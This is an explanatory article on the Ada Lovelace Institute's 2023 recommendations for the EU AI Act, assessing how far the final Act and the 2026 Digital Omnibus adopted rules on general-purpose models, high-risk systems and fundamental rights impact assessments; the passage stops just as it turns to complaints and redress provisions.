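# "An EU AI Act that works for people and society": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 recommendations and the law that followed

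## The briefing and the negotiations it was written for

*An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) is a policy briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It makes 25 recommendations to the politicians and officials who were then negotiating the law's final wording. The cover is dated October 2023, but the opening paragraph has "September 2023 briefing". The briefing was already out on 1 October, when the website Tech Policy Press published *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Connor Dunlop. Dunlop, then the institute's European public policy lead, is the briefing's contact person.

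The institute is an independent research body, founded in 2018, with offices in London and Brussels. Its stated mission is to make data and AI work for people and society, and Dunlop told Hendrix that the AI Act was a big reason for extending its work from Britain to the EU. It receives grants from the European AI & Society Fund, which also supports social justice and digital rights groups (*Interview with Connor Dunlop from the Ada Lovelace Institute*). The briefing is therefore advocacy, but it has 87 footnotes, many of them to the institute's own research.

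### The law and the three drafts

The AI Act is a product-safety law. Most of its rules apply when somebody puts an AI system on the EU market or into use, and they get stricter as the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights increases. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, the next tier, must meet requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025), describes one route into this tier, for systems that are safety components of regulated products. The other route is Annex III, a list of areas and uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. Systems in a lower tier have only transparency duties, such as disclosing that a machine made a piece of content. The Act leaves many other systems unregulated.

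Providers and deployers carry the duties. A provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. If an employer buys software to rank job applications, the employer is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The applicants are what the institute calls "affected persons", a category missing from the first draft of the law.

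The European Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settle a position, and negotiators from all three institutions agree a single text in closed meetings called "trilogues". When speaking to Hendrix, Dunlop expected at least five or six more of these meetings, with policy advisers working on the technical wording in between. An outside organisation cannot table amendments in trilogues, but it can tell the negotiators, article by article, which of the existing drafts to keep. Much of the briefing is advice of this kind.

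The Commission's draft, dated 21 April 2021, treated every system meant for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk, with no further test. It had no separate rules for foundation models, the briefing's term for models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead. According to Dunlop, the Commission knew about such models but expected the law to apply once a deployer used one for a high-risk purpose.

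The Council agreed its draft, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. As Pingen (2023) explains in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft narrowed the definition of AI to systems developed through machine learning and through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The institute read Article 4c of the draft, on general-purpose AI, as letting a developer avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

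The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. This was the most demanding of the three positions on most points that concerned the institute. It included duties for developers of foundation models (Article 28b), a central AI Office, and a right for people to complain and to have decisions explained. It also required a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), in which a deployer writes down before first use how a high-risk system might harm people's rights. Like the Council, though, the Parliament had added a filter that could let some systems in Annex III areas escape the high-risk duties.

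### What the institute asked for

The briefing's summary sorts the recommendations into five areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Central regulator | 5 | An AI Office that monitors the field, issues guidance and coordinates cases across borders |
| Foundation models | 9 | The Parliament's rules in full, with independent checks and staged release on top |
| Outside inspection | 3 | Access and legal protection for outside researchers, and an EU Benchmarking Institute |
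| High-risk list | 3 | No filter, and a clear way to extend the list |
| Affected persons | 5 | Legal recognition, the FRIA, remedies, and a voice in standards and oversight |

The detailed list later in the document has only 24 entries, because it merges the recommendation on open-source models with the one on letting the AI Office add or lift obligations.

The Ada Lovelace Institute endorses the Parliament's text by name in eight of its 25 recommendations, including all five on the central regulator. In the longer explanations, it backs the Parliament on three more: the terms "affected persons" and "deployers", the regulation of foundation models whether or not they are open-source, and wider participation in writing technical standards.

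Elsewhere the institute wanted more than the Parliament had voted for. It proposed a compulsory fee on large developers to fund the AI Office. It wanted foundation models to pass a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent accredited body before sale, with the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would then release models in stages through "structured access", which limits how others can use, modify or copy a model, until regulators had seen how it behaved among real users. The Benchmarking Institute, first raised in the Parliament's industry committee, would develop ways to measure whether a model is safe. A standing citizens' assembly would advise on questions such as the release of large models. The Ada Lovelace Institute also disagreed with both the Parliament and the Council on the filter, preferring the Commission's 2021 method.

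The Parliament's negotiators could be expected to argue for requests such as an AI Office or a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), since Parliament had voted for both, but no negotiator had a mandate to argue for requests such as a citizens' assembly.

### What had changed since 2022

The institute had already tried to shape the Act on 31 March 2022, when it published 18 recommendations, *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022), and a commissioned paper by Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law. Edwards (2022), in *Expert opinion*, found four faults in the Commission's draft. It treated AI as a finished product, although "AI is not a dishwasher" and the firms that adapt a system can matter as much as the firm that built it. It gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems. Its risk categories were not based on reviewable criteria, and it lacked a general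 assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Edwards thought it was politically unrealistic to add such an assessment so late, but little more than a year later the Parliament voted for a version limited to high-risk systems.

The biggest difference between the two sets of recommendations was their treatment of foundation models. Edwards had used OpenAI's GPT-3 as a case study and had objected that an early Council text freed the original developer of liability, but none of the 18 recommendations dealt specifically with such models. The Ada Lovelace Institute left them to further work and named affected persons and remedies as its priorities. A week before the Council settled its position, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had 100 million users while still in beta testing. Dunlop described to Hendrix how this changed the argument. A small firm that builds on another developer's model may have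 no access to the model or its training data, so it cannot meet the Act's data requirements, and some of the duties have to fall on the original developer. By autumn 2023, nine of the 25 recommendations concerned foundation models. None concerned banned practices, which had been the subject of five recommendations in 2022. By then the Parliament's position already included broad bans on biometric surveillance and emotion recognition. Much of the rest carried over, including the word "deployer", reviewable criteria for risk and a way to add new categories to Annex III.

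### How the talks ended

Despite late objections from France, Germany and Italy to the rules for models, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It still needed formal approval, and on 30 January 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) urged the governments and the Parliament to give it. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called the text a "workable, pragmatic compromise" and warned that blocking or delaying it would take the EU "back to square one" and benefit the biggest AI companies. Birtwistle acknowledged "legitimate concerns" but did not discuss the 25 recommendations individually. An organisation that fears losing the whole law has good reason to praise it, so the statement is weak evidence of how closely the deal matched the briefing. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Dunlop was more critical of one part of the deal, the planned code of practice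 for general-purpose models. Dunlop said it looked like a voluntary, industry-led document that was unlikely to hold anyone to account unless further legislation made it binding.

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. It was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July, according to the chronology in European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts due to apply at different times.

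The EU then moved some of those dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The law was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

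In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay by citing late harmonised standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk systems, then an extended deadline in August 2025. European Parliament Research counted one published standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

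With the Omnibus included, the timetable runs as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; penalties, except fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and fines on model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans covering AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
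| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

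In early December 2026, the rules for models apply, but the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), are still a year away. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU extended this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market by November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the requirements.

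### Judging the result

Each recommendation gets one of three verdicts. *Adopted* means the Act as published in July 2024 contains the substance of the request, whatever the wording or article number. *Adopted in part* means the Act has a narrower or weaker rule, or grants only part of the request. *Not adopted* means the Act has nothing equivalent, or does the opposite. A rule that the EU passed in 2024 and postponed in 2026 still counts as adopted. Some verdicts take judgement, because several recommendations combine two or three requests in one sentence.

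A match between a recommendation and the law does not show that the institute influenced the law. The Parliament had voted for the AI Office and the FRIA three months before the briefing came out, so its negotiators had reason to defend both whether or not they read it. Other organisations were asking for the same things. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself cited a joint civil society statement on the filter from that summer, and in 2022 Edwards had described the proposal to say "deployer" as made "alongside others". The 2022 recommendations came early enough to have affected the Parliament's own draft, and perhaps they did, but establishing that would take testimony from the people who wrote the amendments, because similar wording is not enough.

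## Rules for foundation models

Product-safety law works best when a product has a known purpose, because it can be tested for that purpose before sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that foundation models do not fit this pattern, since developers do not release them for a single use or market. The same model might draft advertisements for one customer and summarise patients' notes for another, where a mistake matters far more. Capabilities, and therefore risks, also tend to grow as developers use more data and computing power.

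The long supply chain makes this worse. A fault can start in a model's initial training data, or appear only when a hospital or school connects the model to its own systems. Many firms build on the same model, some after "fine-tuning" it (training it further for a narrower task), so one early error can end up in all their products. The developer can correct or withdraw a model that customers reach through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the developer's servers, but it has no such control over copies that people have downloaded.

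The institute compared foundation models with Class III medical devices in the United States, which it described as novel, complex and partly experimental, with potentially severe consequences. Makers of these devices have to produce evidence of safety and efficacy before sale, and the regulator gains expertise by reviewing that evidence. The comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it is less help in deciding what the developer should prove, because foundation models lack the stated purpose against which a medical device's efficacy is measured.

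Articles 51 to 56 of the final Act set separate rules for these models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these articles as they stand after the July 2026 changes. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, those with the most advanced capabilities.

### Before release

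The institute wanted developers to notify the AI Office or a national regulator when they began a large training run, and to disclose the computing power used and the results of capability tests. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the main condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines extend this duty to the planning phase, because developers allocate computing power before they start training, so the notice could arrive sooner than the institute had asked. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies that keeping a model in-house is not a safe way to avoid the rules.

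The duty is also limited to systemic-risk models. The notice has to show that the model qualifies, for example with an estimate of training compute and how it was calculated, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Test results go in the technical documentation instead, which Article 53 requires the provider to keep up to date but to hand over only if the regulator asks. The recommendation counts as *adopted in part*.

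The institute next recommended a third-party conformity assessment by accredited "notified bodies" with full access to the API and the data. It argued that self-assessments and audits by a developer's own contractors are consistently worse than accredited or governmental ones, although the studies it cited were about auditing and business conduct generally, not AI. It also expected the assessment to help the thousands of downstream firms, which could rely on the result instead of investigating the model themselves.

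Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model itself, using state-of-the-art methods that include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and reduce systemic risks. No outside body has to approve the model before it goes on sale. A provider that wants its model kept out of the systemic-risk category does carry a burden of proof, since the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support, but that burden applies only to classification. This recommendation, the institute's main safeguard before release, was *not adopted*.

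Under the institute's proposal, developers would have released a model in stages through structured access after it passed an assessment, starting with a limited group of users. If serious problems appeared, full release would be delayed or cancelled. The institute's main reason was that some harms cannot be reversed. A developer that has published a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) cannot stop people from misusing the copies. Slow release would also let regulators learn from small numbers of users before a product reached the whole EU market.

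Articles 51 to 56 do not regulate the order or speed of release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access and fine providers took effect in August 2026. These powers do not require every developer to start with a small release, so staged release is *not adopted*.

### Once people are using the model

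For models offered through an API, the institute wanted an easy way for users to report serious risks. The provider would fix the problem where possible and otherwise tell the supervisory authority. This recommendation was *adopted in part*. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Providers of less advanced models do not have this reporting duty. The Act does not require a complaints channel for users, the part of the proposal that would have helped users most directly.

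The AI Office has partly filled the gap. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. These send reports to the regulator, whereas the institute wanted complaints to reach the company that could correct the model quickly.

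The institute also recommended that model developers and application companies tell end users and affected persons which foundation model a product used, but the Act did not adopt this. Such disclosure would let a job applicant harmed by a hiring tool know whose model it used, and let regulators connect similar failures in different products. Article 53 requires developers to inform companies that integrate their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, but the information may go no further. Article 50 requires systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI, but not which model they use.

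### Open-source models

Open-source developers had suggested that only some of the Parliament's rules in Article 28b should apply to them. Open-source software has traditionally been a non-commercial activity, often in the service of science, and volunteer projects cannot easily handle the same paperwork as a large company. The institute replied that AI is different, because building a large model from scratch takes resources that few organisations other than big companies have. It gave examples of companies using openness for their own ends, such as Google releasing Android to control a platform. It also noted that if the original developer is exempt, the compliance work may fall to small businesses that fine-tune its model.

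The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed regulating all foundation models and letting the AI Office exempt those built for public benefit. The Act instead automatically exempts developers from some duties if they meet two conditions. They must use a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model, and they must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. These developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for downstream firms, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content. Systemic-risk models get no exemption, however open they are.

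The verdict is *adopted in part*. The institute won on the most powerful models, and the developers got most of what they wanted for the rest. Article 25 gives downstream firms a little protection. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and it exempts suppliers of open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models. But a developer probably could not sign an agreement with every firm that downloads its model.

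### Extra duties and the 10^25 threshold

The institute wanted the AI Office to have the power to impose further obligations on unusually capable or strategically important models. It listed possible measures for identifying these models, without choosing a definition: spending on training, compute, capability tests, the number of users or business customers, and the number of high-risk systems built on the model. If the EU set thresholds, the institute wanted the AI Office to review them every 12 months and consult everyone concerned.

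Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for the language models in question is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words that the model processes. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

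| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. To help decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model at all, the European Commission uses a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, combined with an ability to generate language or certain other kinds of output.

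A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate compute before they have a model to test. But compute is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between them changes. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice warned that the threshold might soon cover too many models. They had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

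The compute threshold can also cover too few models, because better training algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train and a better method then halves that figure. A new model with the same abilities would need only 7.5 × 10^24 operations and would not trigger the presumption.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a capability may drop out of the category as newer models improve. Whether that matters depends on the kind of risk. A model that can help somebody plan a serious cyberattack does not become less useful to the attacker because better models exist.

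The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. It must also change the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a full new legislative procedure. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as one possible reason for a change. The Act sets no annual deadline for this, however, and the July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25. A yearly review would have forced a regular decision, but changing the threshold could not have fixed both problems, because raising it would miss more of the efficient models and lowering it would catch more of the ordinary ones. The Act would have to rely more on capability tests, which were also on the institute's list.

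The recommendation is *adopted in part*. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, and the Commission can decide that these apply to a particular model. But Article 55 fixes what the duties are, and does not empower the AI Office to add to them or to waive them for a model of public benefit.

### What happened to Articles 28b and 4c

The institute asked the negotiators to accept the Parliament's Article 28b in full and then strengthen it. The Parliament's text regulated all foundation models as one group, and the institute saw tougher rules for the leading models as an addition to those shared rules. The recommendation was *adopted in part*. The negotiators kept the principle that the original developer has duties of its own, but they required only the developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. Under Articles 53 and 55, the developer of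 the 70-billion-parameter model above has to document it but does not have to assess or reduce its risks, unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

The institute wanted the Council's Article 4c removed. The article let developers avoid obligations by using a standard disclaimer that ruled out high-risk uses, which left smaller firms downstream with risks they could not control. The final Act has no such general exemption, and a provider cannot avoid its obligations under Articles 53 and 55 by prohibiting high-risk uses.

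A smaller version of this exemption remains in Article 25(2). Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot and a recruitment firm adapts it to rank job applicants. Because the recruitment firm has changed the system's purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot company would normally have to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But it does not have to cooperate or hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

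This exception is defensible, because a company should not have to support a use it has expressly ruled out. But any seller of a general-purpose system can easily add such an exclusion to its standard terms. The recruitment firm might still get information from the developer of the underlying model under Article 53, but that information would not cover how the chatbot company had modified the model. The verdict on removing the disclaimer is *adopted in part*.

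### The case for lighter rules

The strongest political opposition came from France, Germany and Italy in November 2023. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards describing how a model works, its capabilities and its limits. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) presented this as an alternative to prescriptive obligations.

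The three governments reasoned that the risks lie in the uses of AI, not in the technology itself. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, added that Europe had to regulate only applications if it wanted to compete in "the top AI league". The governments had a point about uses, because the harm a model can do in a hospital depends heavily on what the hospital does with it. But some faults are easier to prevent when the model is developed, and downstream firms often lack the access needed to fix them, as Dunlop had pointed out to Hendrix.

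The deal that December was a compromise. The duties are binding and carry fines, although the joint paper had proposed starting without fines. But the information Article 53 requires for downstream firms resembles a model card, and codes became one of the main ways to comply.

Industry submissions on drafts of the resulting code shifted the dispute to outside testing. One argued for encouraging outside assessment before release only if a model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it and a qualified assessor was available. Another objected that frequent reporting would take engineers away from safety research. These are real difficulties, particularly while few organisations can test the most advanced models. But the condition about expertise would excuse the companies whose models most need outside assessment, because a leading developer will nearly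 always know more about its model than an outsider does.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting providers, civil society and others. It is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show the Commission how they do so. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

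The safety chapter comes closer than the Act to the institute's idea of independent assessment. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft called for enough independent expert testing before deployment, by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The final version, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to bring in qualified evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of them and free from their control. The evaluators need enough time and computing power, and access that may include a version of the model with most safeguards removed. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

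A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the signatory searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. These exceptions resemble two of the three conditions in the industry submission. The third, a lack of expertise inside the company, is not in the final text.

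Even so, an outside evaluator under the Code has much less power than a notified body would have had. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them and decides whether to release the model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises this dependence on companies' own standards. Lena argues that decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing shape a model's safety, but that providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. The Code does require signatories to describe and justify their criteria to the AI Office, so the criticism applies more to what the public can scrutinise than to what the regulator can learn.

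Two more of the institute's ideas appear in the Code in weaker form. Staged access is only one example in a list of possible safety measures. Signatories must also tell users about direct channels for reporting serious incidents, "if available". Neither changes the verdicts, because the Code is voluntary and came a year after the Act.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI among 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including those five and Anthropic. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha are on the list, although their home governments had argued for lighter rules. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and is not on the list.

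Signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have their documentation ready and, if they haven't signed the Code, to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

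## High-risk systems and the rights of people affected by them

A person turned down by a bank or an employer with the help of AI depends mainly on the Act's high-risk rules, because the rules for model developers do little for them. If a system does not count as high-risk, its provider does not have to meet the requirements on data, testing and human oversight, and the people it affects lose most of their rights under the Act. The dispute over which systems count as high-risk was therefore also about whom the Act protects.

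### The filter

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under each heading it lists particular uses. The Commission's 2021 draft made all of them high-risk, but Article 6(3) of the final Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must intend the system for at least one of four things:

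- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (a check for unusual marks by one teacher, say);
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

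A system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work or whether they will repay a debt. The filter therefore cannot exempt software that ranks job applicants, but it probably can exempt software that only deletes duplicate applications. A tool that summarises CVs is harder to classify because, although summarising seems like preparatory work, what the summary leaves out may decide who gets an interview. If the summary comments on an applicant's suitability, the tool is profiling.

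The provider makes this judgement itself and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The Parliament's 2023 version of the filter was stricter. It would have required the provider to send the authority a reasoned notification and given the authority three months to object.

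The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have abolished the registration duty for these systems. The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) keeps the duty, and its preamble calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. But it removes two items from the database entry, the list of countries where the system is available and the short summary of why the provider thought one of the four conditions applied. The entry still shows which condition the provider relied on.

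There is a good case for filtering some systems out of the high-risk category. Under the 2021 draft, a program that tidied up a recruiter's interview notes might have needed the same risk management and documentation as one that chose whom to hire. This would have added a lot of paperwork for very little protection, and given the authorities many more systems to supervise. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that some uses might not belong on the high-risk list, and wanted the AI Office to remove them through guidance once there was evidence that they were harmless. It objected to letting developers and deployers decide for themselves, using tests as vague as "substantial risk" or "purely accessory", because it thought this might undermine the whole regulation.

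The final Act addresses the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint that providers judge their own systems. The four conditions are fairly concrete, and the Commission can add, change or delete them if it has reliable evidence. The Commission also had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. But providers have an interest in finding that their products are exempt, and the penalties for getting this wrong are weak. Under Article 80, an authority that suspects a mistake can re-examine the system and order the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A careless provider that corrects its mistake on time is not fined under this article.

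Lawmakers did not adopt the recommendation against new filters, but the profiling exception keeps many of the systems that worried the institute in the high-risk category.

### Changing the list

The institute's second request was for a way to add new areas to Annex III, not only new uses within the existing ones. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add software that landlords use to screen tenants, since housing might count as an essential private service. Companion chatbots for lonely teenagers fit none of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add them this way, however harmful they proved.

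The EU has to amend the Act itself to add a new heading. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether the list needs changing and send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also evaluate whether to extend the headings or add new ones. Such a review can lead to a legislative proposal, which needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication.

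The institute also wanted affected people to be able to nominate systems for the list, and wanted the Commission to be required to reply with reasons. This was *adopted in part*. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider reports and documented allegations of harm that people have submitted to national authorities, but does not require it to reply to them.

Third, the institute asked for clear criteria that a court could review and that covered systemic and environmental risks. Article 7 largely meets the request for clarity. It lists eleven criteria, including how widely the system is used, whether the people affected can opt out, how much weaker their position is than the deployer's, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. A court could check whether the Commission had considered each criterion, but the Commission keeps a lot of discretion over how to weigh them.

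The institute's recommendation on systemic risk was less successful. The institute had in mind harms such as the combined effect of misinformation on democratic institutions, where the damage to any one person may be too small to notice. The Parliament's text would have let the Commission act on risks to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but the final Article 7 refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 does mention democracy and environmental protection in connection with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the Commission could try to use the Charter to cover such harms. The criteria are also uneven, because the Commission must weigh a system's benefits for "society at large", while the matching criterion for harm refers to multiple persons or a particular group. This recommendation is also *adopted in part*.

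The institute had complained that the 2021 draft put emotion recognition and deepfakes in too low a risk tier. Emotion recognition is now in Annex III, except where the Act bans it. Deepfakes are still subject only to transparency duties, apart from the sexual material that the Omnibus has banned.

### A name for the people affected

The 2021 draft called the organisation operating a system its "user" but had no term for the people the system affected, such as a student whose final grade it determined. The institute asked the negotiators to replace "user" with "deployer" and to define "affected persons". This recommendation was *adopted in part*. The negotiators switched to "deployer" but did not define "affected persons" in Article 3, even though Article 2 includes those located in the EU in the Act's scope and Article 86 gives them a right.

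The Parliament had proposed a definition that covered any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by" an AI system. The words "otherwise affected by" would have mattered most. If a public authority uses AI to cut a parent's benefits, the parent is subject to the decision, but the children are affected too. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the children count. Article 86 also covers only people who are subject to a decision.

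### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The institute argued that technical choices about AI are often choices about rights. It gave the example of a system that recommends criminal sentences, where somebody has to decide how many false positives are acceptable and measuring accuracy cannot settle the question. It therefore endorsed the Parliament's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

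Article 27 requires a FRIA from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services, for any Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for their life or health insurance. The assessment has six elements:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
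3. the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, in light of the provider's information;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints mechanism.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office. The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, but it must update anything out of date.

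The amendments that the European Parliament (2023) adopted that June went a good deal further in their Article 29a. ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) welcomed the fact that companies as well as public institutions would have to assess their systems. (ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, works on civil society's legal rights.)

| | Parliament's Article 29a | Final Article 27 |
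|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance |
| Consultation | Involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond; smaller firms exempt | None required |
| No plan to reduce the risks | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the authority | No equivalent rule |
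| Publication | Summary from public authorities and the largest platforms | Public authorities enter a summary in the EU database, part of which is closed to the public |

The third row is the most important. Under Article 29a, the assessment could have stopped a deployment. Under Article 27, a deployer can describe a serious risk, explain how it will respond if the harm occurs, send the form to the authority and start using the system. Article 27 also omits the Parliament's requirement to verify that the use complies with fundamental rights law. An authority can still intervene under its general powers, but the deployer does not have to decide whether it should go ahead. The recommendation is *adopted in part*.

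The Omnibus changed the paperwork for the FRIA but not its six elements. Many deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where that assessment already meets one of the FRIA obligations, they may now cross-refer to it or copy parts of it into the FRIA. This is sensible, though a data protection assessment may contain little on matters such as unfair treatment. The FRIA template must now allow for these cross-references. The July 2026 text still leaves the AI Office to develop the template and sets no deadline, even though deployers need it to notify the authority in the way the Act prescribes.

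### Complaints, explanations and courts

An assessment before use will not prevent every harm, so the institute also backed Chapter 3a of the Parliament's text, which gave people ways to respond after harm occurs. Pop writes in *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI* that more than 120 human rights and civil society groups had raised concerns about how the Commission's draft protected rights.

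Four provisions of the final Act come from this part of the debate.

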